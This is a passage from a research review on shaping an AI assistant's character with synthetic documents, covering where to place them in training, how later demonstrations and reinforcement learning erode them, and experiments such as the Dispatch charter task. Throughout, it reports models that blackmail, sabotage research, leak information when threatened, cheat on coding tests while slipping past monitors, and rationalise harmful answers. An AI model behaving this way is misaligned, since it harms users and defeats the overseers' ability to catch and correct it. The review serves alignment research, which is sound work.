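The researchers conclude that documents added in midtraining provide most of the benefit. That holds with the helpful-and-harmless prompt, but without it the midtraining model kept only about half of the improvement. It's odd that this model did worse than the model given the same 500 million tokens of documents in the final stage. The reason may be that the documents made up only 1% of the midtraining text but half of the final-stage text, though no run separates the effect of concentration from that of position.

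The capability scores are averages over seven benchmarks. Most of the loss from using documents throughout came from ARC-Easy (school science questions), which fell from 85% to 74%, and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), which fell from 66% to 55%. Both late models instead lost 6 points on MMLU. Some of these changes may be due to chance, but a developer should expect some loss of capability.

Position can also reverse an effect. The researchers trained other models on documents about misaligned AIs. After post-training, these models made misaligned choices about 45% of the time if the documents came late and 27% if they appeared throughout pretraining, compared with 35% for the ordinary model. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to target in post-training.

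A commenter on a LessWrong post about *Alignment Pretraining* suspected that the documents' content mattered more than their timing, because the documents were so similar to the test questions. The commenter proposed training an ordinary pretrained model on the same documents before post-training. The final-stage model comes close to that experiment, and its good result supports the commenter's view of timing. The scenarios without documents rule out memorised answers, but similarity to the test remains a concern because these scenarios have the same format and cover similar dilemmas.

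The study also included no RL. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes placing such documents between pretraining and capabilities-focused RL. Geodesic Research, which ran the original study, now says the method isn't a universal solution under production post-training.

### The case for starting earlier

A better-matched comparison favours early training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short reflections into about 10% of their pretraining documents. Each reflection averages 53 tokens and comments on the preceding text in the first person, as an assistant that follows a constitution would. One 3-billion-parameter model was trained on the reflections throughout its 500 billion tokens of pretraining, while another was trained on the same reflections only in midtraining. Both then had the same SFT.

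The early model followed the constitution more closely than the midtraining model. In moral dilemmas unlike its training data, it chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often, while the midtraining model did no better than a model trained without reflections. But the midtraining model was at least as good at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. A third model was trained on the reflections at both points and did well on all three measures, though this meant it trained on each reflection twice.

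Both studies found that midtraining alone was weaker than early exposure on value-laden choices. Minder and colleagues didn't try a separate, concentrated stage at the end of base training, so their results aren't evidence against the late position that worked best in *Alignment Pretraining*.

Their early advantage on the dilemmas was only about 4 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, so a small pilot could easily miss it. The advantage on the dilemmas also appeared only when the SFT answers expressed the same persona as the reflections, not when they were ordinary answers to the same prompts.

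Starting at the first token isn't always best. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They began adding rewritten harmful web pages, refusals and warning tags after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, and used only safe text before that point. Under ordinary sampling, the instruction-tuned models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, although they had seen less of the added material. When the researchers used the warning tags to steer generation away from harmful text, starting at 0% worked best.

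Results from training on these data are indirect evidence about personas, because the data teach a model to handle harmful content, which is only part of a character. The results show that the advice in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* to introduce specialist text as early as possible doesn't automatically apply to safety training.

Most developers will decide where to place persona documents based on cost. Even the small models in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours each. A developer who changes Marlow's character every few months can't pretrain again each time.

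### Documents just before chat training

Anthropic's experiments used a sequence that required less compute. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, then fine-tuned it on a small set of general chats to teach it the conversational format rather than any particular behavior. With a large, carefully built set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Even a model trained on just 14 million tokens of stories misbehaved noticeably less than one with the same chat training but no stories.

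They put documents first for two main reasons. First, safety training can't cover every situation, and they think that in situations it doesn't cover, the model falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect of AIs, including those in science fiction. In one test scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Documents can change these expectations before the chats build on them. Second, documents give the model a detailed picture of the character, so later demonstrations of a few traits may bring out the rest.

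Both reasons are plausible, but Kutasov and colleagues don't report a run with the same documents placed after the chats. The drop from 65% to 19% therefore shows that documents help in this position, but doesn't show that it is the best one. The models also hadn't fully adopted the character afterwards. They gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and better demonstrations didn't eliminate the difference.

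Google DeepMind's interpretability team has tried both starting points. Its first pipeline for Gemini 3 Flash started from a checkpoint that had already been through SFT. The team spent many weeks without getting good results from documents, and often saw severe losses of capability.

The later recipe generally started from a pretrained checkpoint. The team trained it on the trait documents, then on ordinary SFT data with some of the trait chats mixed in. For the four tests of conduct mentioned earlier, it checked whether the model would:

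- validate a therapy client's delusions
- break constraints to meet a performance target
- take harmful actions, such as leaking information, when its goals or autonomy were under threat
- abandon a trait during five turns of pressure from an auditor that changed its tactics.

In this recipe, adding documents often improved results beyond what the chats achieved alone, and general capabilities changed little. This is useful evidence from a much stronger model than those in the pretraining studies.

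The team speculates that the pretrained starting point helped because the model didn't yet have chat skills that the documents could damage. Starting there also made the tests easier to interpret, since a model that has forgotten how to call tools can look like one that refuses to misuse them. However, the successful document sets also differed in other ways, including stricter review and a fuller description of how to trade off the traits. The team didn't run a comparison that changed only the starting point.

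### Documents after chat training

Some developers have no base model to start from. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models only in post-trained form, so Apollo Research had to train them on documents after chat training. In the discussion of *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Apollo's researchers acknowledge that this order is far from ideal because it increased gibberish and lowered benchmark scores. Another researcher replied that their team had run general midtraining, then documents, then SFT on Nemotron 3 120B. That model acted on the documents and was as capable as one trained without them.

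More chat training after the documents can repair much of the damage. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained the finished gpt-oss-20b on documents about a constitution. They then used SFT on answers that obeyed it, mixed with mathematics and coding problems, followed by RL that rewarded obeying it. Scores for science knowledge and instruction following dropped after the documents but had almost recovered by the end. The models also adopted the constitution's more arbitrary preferences, almost always choosing American companies and the cheeses it listed.

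A developer with access to both the base and chat versions of a model can avoid training the chat model on documents. Baines and colleagues trained the base version of a Gemma 4 model on documents about the Charter, then added the resulting weight change to the public chat version:

$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_{\text{chat}} + (\theta_{\text{docs}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

This is the same sum as the Llama 3 merge in *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, with the terms in a different order. After SFT on demonstrations consistent with both following the Charter and seeking profit, the grafted model followed the Charter 34 points more often than a control. The effect was weaker than in the other models, which had chat training after the documents, but the models also differed.

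In the study of compassion for animals, the chat model that Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained on documents lost its lead over their QA model after further training on 5,000 ordinary instruction examples. The first 2,500 cut its score from 76.8% to 47.9%. At first, this seems like strong evidence against putting documents after chat training.

They suggest that order may explain why the effects in *Alignment Pretraining* lasted longer, since its models saw the documents before any chat training. But they also trained the base version of Llama on compassion documents, and ordinary SFT still greatly reduced its scores, which weakens this explanation.

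The amount of training is at least as good an explanation. The animal study used about 5 million tokens of documents and trained small additions to the model, while *Alignment Pretraining* used at least 500 million and updated the whole model. The tests also differed, with one study scoring open-ended answers and the other scoring choices between two actions.

Some of the effect lasted in the animal study. The documents never mentioned humans, but after instruction tuning, the model trained on them still showed more compassion towards humans than a control trained on documents about urban density.

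### Which position to try first

For a developer with a base model, a short stage just before SFT is the best first choice. It takes little enough compute to repeat, it came close to the best result in *Alignment Pretraining*, and SFT can then teach or repair chat skills. That study's equal mix of persona documents and earlier training data is a reasonable starting point. The developer should compare versions only after post-training, because base model rankings can be misleading.

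A developer who is already planning to pretrain a model has good reason to include some persona text from early on and repeat it near the end. A developer who has only a chat model should train it on the persona documents before another round of SFT that includes ordinary tasks. If the base version is also available, grafting is worth comparing with this approach.

Mixing documents into SFT is the least explored position. It resembles the mixed training that worked well for facts, and it would keep training the model on conversation while it learned the persona. But none of these persona studies compares it with a separate document stage. Baines and colleagues tested a related idea. For two of the Charter's rules, they replaced the documents' examples of following the rule with descriptions. The documents then did less to make the model follow those rules, which suggests that combining description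 and example helps even before chat training.

### Why facts and personas seem to need opposite orders

Jiang and colleagues got better answers by training on questions before new documents, a method called pre-instruction-tuning, yet persona developers usually put documents before demonstrations. These approaches conflict less than they appear to, because pre-instruction-tuning starts with questions about similar documents rather than the general conversations that a finished assistant has already seen.

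Pre-instruction-tuning suits a stream of new documents without questions. But a persona developer usually has one character to teach and can write as many demonstrations of it as the budget allows, so the model can practise on Marlow directly and has less need to practise on other characters.

Ending training with documents could also erode more skills in an assistant than in the models from the fact experiments. Those models only had to give short answers, so a few QA pairs in the final stage could preserve that format. An assistant has to hold long conversations and use tools, and a few short answers wouldn't preserve those skills.

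Finally, ending with the document suits a test of recall, because a model that has just read about the Varden Bridge is well placed to answer questions about it. But Marlow's last training stage has to produce good conduct, and the developer will probably need SFT and RL for other skills anyway. Persona documents therefore have to work after a lot of further training, which the experiments on pre-instruction-tuning didn't test.

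Putting persona questions before persona documents might still work, but there seems to be no published test of that order. The closest is an unintended comparison in *Alignment Pretraining*, which included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in midtraining to familiarise the models with the test format. The final-stage model saw these questions before its persona documents, while the midtraining model saw the two together. The final-stage model did better, as one would expect from pre-instruction-tuning, but this could equally be because its documents were more concentrated.

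For a proper test, the developer could invent several other assistants as practice personas, write documents and demonstrations for each, and train a model on all of these together. The model would then train on Marlow's documents, followed by general chats. A second model would train on the same material, but with Marlow's documents before the practice personas.

If the explanation for facts also holds for personas, the first model should learn from the practice assistants how a character's description relates to its behavior, and apply this to Marlow. The model might also blend the characters, so the practice assistants should have distinct names and some traits that Marlow clearly lacks.

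## Choosing the demonstrations that follow the documents

Suppose a developer has trained a model on Marlow's documents and then writes demonstrations in which the assistant always admits a mistake that the user was about to find anyway. The model could learn from these to be honest, or to confess only when it is about to be caught. Both motives predict the same replies in training, so the loss is the same for both, but they lead to different behavior when nobody would notice the mistake. The developer hopes that the earlier training on documents about Marlow's honesty will lead the model to adopt the honest motive.

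### From descriptions to behavior

A model can learn a behavior from descriptions alone. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven fictional chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. They then prompted the models to reply as those chatbots. The models failed when the training data only repeated each description, but had some success when it also included paraphrases. Adding demonstrations of other chatbots raised accuracy further, which is mildly encouraging for the practice personas proposed above.

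Descriptions have much less influence when demonstrations contradict them. Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, don't show*, fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat on conversations in which it refused to give medical advice, together with statements that it should give advice about certain body parts. The statements had only a slight effect, which Meinke and Evans compare to raising the chance of giving advice from 1% to 3%. The change in log-odds they report (0.58) implies a smaller rise, from 1% to just under 2%.

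Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, first trained GPT-4o on questions and answers describing three chatbots, one of which uses words that begin with vowels. They then trained it on demonstrations, which were replies that never named the chatbot and contained a rising share of such words. The model learned this behavior more strongly than a model trained without the descriptions, but that model also had less fine-tuning.

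Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a method called model spec midtraining. The model first trains on documents that explain a specification of its behavior, then on demonstrations. In one experiment, the demonstrations show a liking for cream cheese. One set of documents connects this liking with affordability, and another connects it with America. The researchers then test whether the model favors affordability or America more generally.

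Documents about America might make a model more pro-American without any help from the cheese. Baines and colleagues, who approximately reproduced the experiment on six open models, therefore calculated how much more the documents mattered when the demonstrations followed:

$$\Delta = (T_{\text{docs+demos}} - T_{\text{demos}}) - (T_{\text{docs}} - T_{\text{neither}})$$

Here $T$ is the strength of the trait. A positive $\Delta$ means the documents changed what the model learned from the demonstrations. Of the twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five could have been zero. Mistral-Nemo had the strongest affordability effect but no America effect, while Llama showed the reverse. The method evidently works in some cases, but it's hard to predict which.

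Google DeepMind adapted the same method for Gemini 3 Flash. Its documents and demonstrations conveyed the same traits, so the results show that their effects can add up, but not that documents can resolve an ambiguity in the demonstrations.

### The Dispatch task

Dispatch, the shipping-dispatcher experiment by Baines and colleagues, is a cleaner test because the model would have learned little about this invented job in pretraining. The AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following the Charter, which never mentions price, or by choosing the cheapest crew. The payment for each voyage is fixed, so the cheapest crew also brings the most profit.

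Under the Charter, a crew qualifies if its skill at least matches the voyage's difficulty, it has completed fewer than three voyages that week, and it has any specialty the voyage requires. The voyage goes to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year. Ties go to the crew with the most days since its last assignment, then the most deferrals that quarter, then the lowest registry number.

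In one demonstration, the voyage has a difficulty of 4. All five crews have the required specialty and are under the weekly limit.

| Crew | Skill | Total quote in the demonstration | Total quote if Kest charged 200 coins more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 405 | 605 |
| Uvara | 2 | 510 | 510 |
| Ilyan | 3 | 795 | 795 |
| Jorra | 2 | 815 | 815 |
| Aldren | 3 | 890 | 890 |

Only Kest is skilled enough, and Kest is also the cheapest, so this demonstration is ambiguous. The assistant replies only with a ledger entry that assigns the voyage to Kest, without giving a reason. If Kest charged 200 coins more, the Charter would still require Kest, but a clerk who wanted profit would send Uvara. In the dockets used for testing, the Charter's choice cost on average about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest crew.

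The main experiments used GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 110 billion parameters. One copy trained on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the Charter (four passes over about 47.5 million tokens). Another trained on documents about clerks who maximise profit, and a control trained only on general text. All three then trained on the same general chat data and 8,192 demonstrations. The table shows how often each model followed the Charter when the motives conflicted.

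| Subject of the documents | All demonstrations ambiguous | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| General text | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

As hoped, when the demonstrations were ambiguous, the documents determined which motive the model acted on, in both directions. Before the demonstrations, the model trained on Charter documents had followed the Charter only 33% of the time, compared with 16% for the control, so $\Delta$ is 36 points. That figure is rough because many of the early replies were unusable.

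The effect was weaker in smaller models. Gemma 3 27B followed the Charter 75% of the time with the documents and 43% without them. A 4-billion-parameter version showed no effect.

### What 164 demonstrations can undo

Just 164 demonstrations favouring profit were enough to undo the effect of the Charter documents. The loss covers only the assistant's reply, which is about 2% of each demonstration, so the 164 demonstrations trained the model on a few thousand tokens at most. Increasing the Charter documents from 190 million tokens to a billion raised the contaminated model's score only from 13% to 17%.

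This result is less surprising given that the other 98% of the demonstrations contained no evidence about the motive. Suppose the documents set the model's initial odds between the two motives. An ambiguous demonstration leaves those odds unchanged, while each conflicting one multiplies them in favour of profit. After 164 of these, even very strong initial odds would be overturned. In this sense the model drew a reasonable conclusion from its data. This would still be a problem for a developer, because in practice the 164 exceptions would probably be uncaught errors.

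The odds can't be the whole explanation. Baines and colleagues also tried a mixture in which 10% of the demonstrations favoured the Charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest were ambiguous. This mixture removed most of the documents' effect, even though the two conflicting groups should have cancelled out and let the documents determine the model's choice. The model may have learned some other pattern that fitted both groups, but the experiment doesn't identify one.

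The reverse contamination had a less decisive effect. After training on profit documents and then 164 examples favouring the Charter, GLM-4.5-Air was divided, choosing the Charter's crew 38% of the time and the cheapest crew 46%. This does not support Baines and colleagues' statement that the model switched to the Charter, though the corresponding Gemma 27B model did switch, following the Charter 78% of the time.

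Without any Charter documents, 164 demonstrations favouring the Charter raised the control model's score from 37% to 77%. In Gemma 27B, they raised the control's score to 85%, compared with 75% for documents combined with ambiguous demonstrations. If a developer can write demonstrations in which the motives conflict, a few of them may therefore work as well as a very large set of documents.

### Why ordinary tests missed the change

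The conversational tests that did not distinguish the 90% model from the 13% model were varied. Baines and colleagues quizzed the models on the Charter's clauses, asked how they would pick a crew, and checked whether the Charter's rules appeared in their answers to unrelated problems, such as a choice between two equally qualified nurses. They also posed everyday dilemmas in which a fairness policy favoured one supplier but another was cheaper.

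Even a behavioral test could miss the difference if following the rules requires little sacrifice. As the Charter's choice required more sacrifice, the contaminated model followed the Charter much less often, whereas the other model's choices stayed about the same. For Marlow, this means including test cases where admitting a mistake has serious consequences, such as delaying a product launch.

Reminding Gemma 27B in the prompt that it was a dispatcher, or that it should follow the Charter, also made no significant difference unless the prompt listed the rules.

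### When most demonstrations support the persona

In Dispatch, the ambiguous demonstrations did not contradict the 164 bad ones. Real persona demonstrations usually show the right behavior, so they and the documents should reinforce each other. Baines and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by repeating another of Li and colleagues' experiments, on harmful actions by AI agents.

| Demonstrations that oppose the specification | Harmful behavior with documents | Harmful behavior without documents |
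|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |

The documents helped, but harmful behavior still increased fivefold when 2% of the demonstrations opposed the specification. At 20%, the model trained on documents had a harmful behavior rate of 67%, as high as before any of this training. Qwen3-32B was more resistant and returned to its original level only at 80%.

Li and colleagues reported that the documents protected better than this, but in their comparison the model with no bad demonstrations already misbehaved about 50% of the time, so its behavior had little room to get worse. Elsewhere, their paper gives 5% for the same condition, and Baines and colleagues measured 3% when they tested the released model. The steeper decline in the reproduction is therefore more believable.

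### Using documents to contain bad demonstrations

Sometimes a developer knows that the demonstrations contain something unwanted but needs them for another reason. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare a model for this in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They trained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron base model on documents about a "quarantine" mode, marked by an invented token, in which AIs may behave badly though they behave well outside it. After general chat training, they fine-tuned the model on harmful financial, medical and sports advice, some of it in German or Shakespearean English, with a prompt that put the model in quarantine mode.

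The model gave harmful advice 21% of the time when tested without the token, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but no documents. On tests of broader misbehavior, the rates were 17% and 41%. The model still carried over the writing styles to some degree, so the documents partly determined which features of the demonstrations spread.

The method isn't reliable yet. It didn't work robustly in 30- and 550-billion-parameter models, and prompts that resembled the training prompts brought back some of the bad behavior even without the token. A simpler method called inoculation prompting, which asks for harmful advice in the training prompt and drops that request afterwards, reduced harmful advice further and preserved the styles better. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also reports that documents presenting cheating on tasks as compatible with good behavior didn't stop the cheating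 from leading to wider misbehavior. Removing the bad demonstrations is safer where possible.

### Rules that no demonstration uses

No set of demonstrations can cover every situation, so developers also hope models will learn the rules the demonstrations leave out from documents. Baines and colleagues tested this with two of the Charter's seven rules, the weekly limit and the tie-break on deferrals. The documents covered both rules, but no demonstration had an answer that depended on either one. In every demonstration in this experiment, the clerk followed the Charter against its own financial interest.

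Models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly with or without the documents. On the two undemonstrated rules, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 27B. These are real improvements, but even GLM-4.5-Air still broke the rules about half the time, too often to say it had usefully learned them. The demonstrations may have made these two rules harder to learn, because a model could get every demonstration right while ignoring the crews' weekly totals and deferrals listed in each docket.

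The gain for these two rules shrank when descriptive text replaced the worked cases. About half of the original documents had worked through a case, for example by showing why a crew with four deferrals won a voyage over three others with the same record. Baines and colleagues held the amount of text constant and report that the gain was "reduced by a factor of" 0.73 in GLM-4.5-Air and 0.35 in Gemma 27B. These figures could be either the fraction lost or the fraction that remained, so GLM's 34-point gain may have shrunk to about 9 points or only to about 25.

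A separate run with Gemma 12B gives a clearer figure. After ambiguous demonstrations, the model followed the Charter 65% of the time if its documents included worked cases and 37% if they didn't, compared with 22% for the control. Removing the cases removed about two thirds of the gain over the control. The documents without worked cases still contained brief illustrations, so purely abstract statements of the rules might have done worse.

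### Demonstrations can weaken an undemonstrated rule

Baines and colleagues found a more worrying pattern with "Python 4", a fictional version of the programming language. The documents described eight unusual rules, among other features. The demonstrations followed four of them, such as ending every line with two semicolons and counting list positions from one. They never followed the other four, such as writing AND in capitals and putting underscores in large numbers. The table shows how often models followed the undemonstrated rules on problems designed to require them.

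| Model | No demonstrations | 256 demonstrations | 1,024 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 48% | 25% | 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 75% | 68% | 50% |

The models had learned these rules from the documents, then used them less as they trained on more demonstrations. No demonstration broke the rules, because an interpreter had checked that every solution ran without warnings. Apparently, training on a thousand examples of Python 4 code that never used the rules was enough to cause the decline. The documents still had a lasting effect, since models that hadn't trained on them almost never used these rules.

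Increasing the number of demonstrations from 256 to 1,024 also did more harm than good. It raised GLM-4.5-Air's use of the four demonstrated rules by less than 1 point, from about 90% to 91%, but lowered its use of the other rules by 18 points.

Ordinary coding scores did not reveal the problem, because a model can solve a task without following the rule that the task was meant to test. Success rose even on problems whose reference solutions used the undemonstrated rules, because the models found workarounds, such as multiplying matrices with nested lists instead of the new operator.

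### How far the results carry over

Dispatch and Python 4 are artificial tasks with definite answers, and a character like Marlow's is much less precise. The Dispatch replies also contained no reasoning, whereas Kutasov and colleagues got their best results from demonstrations that explained the assistant's choices. Baines and colleagues added phrases such as a sign-off "under the Charter" to the replies of a 12-billion-parameter model, with little effect, but these phrases only labelled the replies and didn't explain the choices in them.

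Each Dispatch score is based on 3,000 decisions, so sampling error is small. But most settings had only one training run, so differences of a few points between models may not replicate. The team also used public recipes and acknowledges that AI companies may have better ones. Even so, the fall from 90% to 13% doesn't look like chance, especially as the same contamination had a similar effect in the two larger Gemma 3 models. Reinforcement learning on ambiguous dockets also weakened the documents' influence, so the problem isn't limited to supervised demonstrations.

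### Checking a set of demonstrations

Before writing demonstrations, the developer should list the other motives that could explain each trait. Marlow might admit mistakes because it fears being caught, or because users usually thank it. To rule these motives out, some demonstrations should show Marlow admitting errors that nobody would have found, and users reacting angrily when it admits them. The Dispatch results suggest that a few hundred such examples can make a large difference.

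The next step is to look for demonstrations that contradict the documents. One way is to give a language model the persona documents and the user's request, without the assistant's reply, and ask what Marlow would do. A person can then read the cases where the prediction and the actual reply disagree. The whole dataset is worth checking, because if 2% of the demonstrations contradicted the documents, a random sample of 100 would include none of them about 13% of the time.

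Google DeepMind's audit instead looks for habits that are too common. A language model scans batches of transcripts for recurring patterns, the developer merges the patterns that appear in more than one scan, and automatic graders count how often each occurs in a larger sample. This should detect when an assistant asks too many clarifying questions, but it could easily miss a rare contradiction. The team also warns that if a trait is appropriate in every demonstration, the model may learn to show it all the time. Marlow's data therefore needs plenty of finished tasks with no mistake to admit, or the assistant might start admitting to mistakes it never made.

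To measure coverage, the developer should count, for each rule, the demonstrations whose right answer would change without it. For example, a docket that only lists weekly totals doesn't demonstrate the weekly limit. If a rule's count is zero, it is best to write demonstrations for it or, if that isn't possible, to include worked cases in the documents. The developer should then test the rules that had a count of zero separately before and after SFT, and use fewer demonstrations if the extra ones make the model worse at applying them without improving anything else.

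## What reinforcement learning does to a persona learned from documents

Most assistants go through reinforcement learning (RL) after training on demonstrations, so the effect of Marlow's documents has to last through a stage that includes no examples of how Marlow would act.

Published results differ on whether the benefit of training on documents lasts through reinforcement learning (RL). Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that it did. OpenAI found little benefit after RL except on questions close to the documents. Baines and colleagues found that less of the benefit remained after RL on the Dispatch task than after training on supervised demonstrations.

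| | Kutasov and colleagues | OpenAI | Baines and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A small Claude model | A model similar to o4-mini | Gemma 4 26B |
| Documents | Claude's constitution | Scenarios in which AIs behave well or badly | The dispatchers' Charter |
| What RL rewarded | Harmless behavior | Correct answers in mathematics, coding and reasoning | The crew that both the Charter and profit favour |
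| Benefit after RL | Present on every evaluation | Present near the documents, mostly absent elsewhere | Small without reasoning, moderate with it |

### Harmlessness training at Anthropic

Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of the model:

1. SFT on general chat and agent data, mostly mathematics and coding, with no documents.
2. Constitution documents, then the same general data.
3. Constitution documents, then high-quality demonstrations of harmlessness.
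4. Constitution documents, then high-quality answers about the model's values and beliefs.

All four versions went through the same harmlessness RL and were tested during training on honeypots, questions about the constitution and an automated alignment assessment. The versions with documents kept their advantage on all three. The version without documents also improved but didn't catch up.

The cleanest evidence comes from comparing the first two versions, which differ only in the documents. Kutasov and colleagues also say that documents and good demonstrations interact positively with RL, but this is harder to judge because no version had the better demonstrations without the documents.

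This was a fairly easy test of whether the persona would persist, since the reward favoured the same conduct as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. They also can't explain why RL improved the model's recall of the constitution but not its alignment scores on open-ended questions.

The RL environments also mattered. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to chats containing harmful requests. The tools were never useful for the task, but the model improved slightly faster on the honeypots, where an AI acts through tools.

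### Reasoning training at OpenAI

OpenAI took its documents from *Alignment Pretraining*. It trained one model on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AIs behave well, another on the same number in which they behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then received SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training because that could have hidden the documents' effect. The models ended up about equally capable.

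On multiple-choice questions like those the documents were based on, the good-AI model did best and the bad-AI model did worst, as expected. The gaps between models were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on questions drawn from an AI safety textbook.

The pattern was different on seven chat tests, which included deception in conversations based on real ChatGPT traffic, compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models, and willingness to remove safety checks. The good-AI and bad-AI models scored about the same on five of them. The good-AI model did better on blackmail, and the bad-AI model did better on a benchmark about concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the model without documents on every test, and much better on those two.

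Whether the documents were about AI safety seems to have mattered more than how the AIs in them behaved. OpenAI suggests that the documents made alignment failures more salient, which helped the models learn good behavior from RL. The documents may instead have made the models better at detecting when they were being tested. OpenAI tested neither explanation.

The three models' average scores didn't differ significantly on agent tests, which included scheming scenarios and coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating.

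RL may not have erased the persona, since scores on the multiple-choice questions stayed flat or fell only slightly during RL for the good-AI model and the one without documents. The documents may never have had much influence on the chat and agent tests. RL also raised scores on every chat test except blackmail, even without safety training, and this effect was larger than any difference between the documents.

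### Dispatch without demonstrations

Baines and colleagues compared supervised demonstrations with RL on ambiguous dockets, starting from the grafted Gemma 4 model described earlier. They then tested the resulting models on dockets where the Charter and profit conflict.

After training on demonstrations, the documents raised Charter-following by 34 points over a control, according to the paper's text. After RL without reasoning, they raised it by only 8 points, and all the models chose the most profitable crew slightly more than half the time.

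The drop may be smaller than it looks. The paper's full table of results gives 40% for the Charter model and 20% for the control after training on demonstrations, a gap of 20 points. The Charter model had also trained on 190 million tokens before the comparison, and the control on only 50 million. RL still seems to have weakened the effect, but by how much is uncertain.

When the models could reason before answering, the Charter documents gave a moderate advantage before RL, and this shrank only slightly afterwards. Reasoning may have helped preserve the advantage, but this run was also shorter, at 256 steps compared with 768 for the run without reasoning. In its reasoning, the model often used the Charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had forgotten some rules or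 was ignoring them.

The RL method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), shows why the reward couldn't protect the Charter. The model writes several replies to each prompt, and each reply $i$ gets an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reply's reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely. On an ambiguous docket, a reply that chooses the right crew gets the same reward whether the model applied the Charter or compared prices.

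Comparing prices is also the easier calculation, especially for a model that has to answer immediately, so RL might reinforce it simply because it produces more right answers. This is a guess, and it doesn't fully explain why demonstrations, which are just as ambiguous, preserved more of the Charter's influence.

### Why the results differ

The content of the documents is a more likely explanation than their quantity, since Anthropic's largest sets of constitution documents were about as big as OpenAI's. Anthropic's documents described Claude's own character in detail, while OpenAI's were about fictional AIs facing particular choices. Nobody seems to have applied the same RL to models trained on each kind of document.

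The reward also differed. Anthropic rewarded harmlessness, while a correct proof or a working program earns the same reward regardless of the model's character. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that character persisted in Anthropic's work because the RL didn't reward the opposite behavior. That can't be enough by itself, since OpenAI's RL wasn't designed to reward bad behavior either.

OpenAI found that the gap between its models shrank as the tests got further from the documents. Anthropic's honeypots were also far from its documents, but the benefit remained. Both companies tested blackmail, and their results agree there, since OpenAI's good-AI documents also helped.

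The Dispatch experiment shows what can happen when a reward fits more than one motive, but Baines and colleagues didn't run RL on dockets where the motives conflict, so the experiment doesn't show that the ambiguity caused the loss.

The most useful missing experiment would train a single model on persona documents, then give one copy harmlessness RL and another reasoning RL. Until someone runs it, the type of reward and the type of document are both plausible explanations.

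### When the reward opposes the persona

In the hardest case, Khursheed and colleagues used documents, SFT and RL to train gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution, then ran further RL that rewarded it for breaking the constitution's rules.

In one experiment, the reward favoured answering harmful requests if they were written as mathematics problems. The original gpt-oss-20b went from answering 8% of such requests to 82% in 60 steps. The constitution-trained models had reached 60% by then, and after 120 steps they were about as harmful as the original. Continuing to reward the models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the rise further, but they still reached 65%.

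A model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm was delayed about as much, so even the delay wasn't due to that rule.

The constitution did change how the models reasoned. Before 92% of their harmful answers, their reasoning contained an argument that their rules didn't cover the request, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The same was true of 34% of the original model's harmful answers.

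In the other experiment, models were rewarded in coding environments where they could cheat. The constitution-trained models still learned to cheat on coding tests, even when questions about the constitution made up about a quarter of the training. On one set of tests, automated monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating than of the original model's.

Outside the rewarded behavior, more of the character survived:

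- On single-turn writing tasks with an exploitable grading rule, the constitution-trained models cheated about half as often as the original.
- Learning to answer the disguised requests made the original model lie more, but barely affected the others.
- The preference for certain cheeses mostly lasted, but the preference for America often faded, even when the RL didn't oppose the constitution or still rewarded it.

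So a developer can't check one trait and assume the rest have lasted equally well. These results come from one small model trained with deliberately artificial rewards.

### Preparing the model for bad rewards

A developer who knows that later training will reward unwanted behavior can prepare the model with inoculation midtraining, which uses documents about a "quarantine" mode in which AIs may misbehave. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with RL after the supervised experiments described earlier.

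During reinforcement learning, the model answered about 15,400 questions on health, money and extreme sports, and a judge rewarded dangerous advice. Every training conversation placed the model in quarantine mode. The tests did not use this mode.

Without preparation, the model misbehaved at close to the maximum rate, even on tests unrelated to the training questions. With the best document set, which covered risky advice, AIs acting against people, and AIs helping malicious users, misbehavior outside quarantine stayed near zero in every RL run. With inoculation prompting, where the prompt requests the bad behavior during training, misbehavior spread in at least one run.

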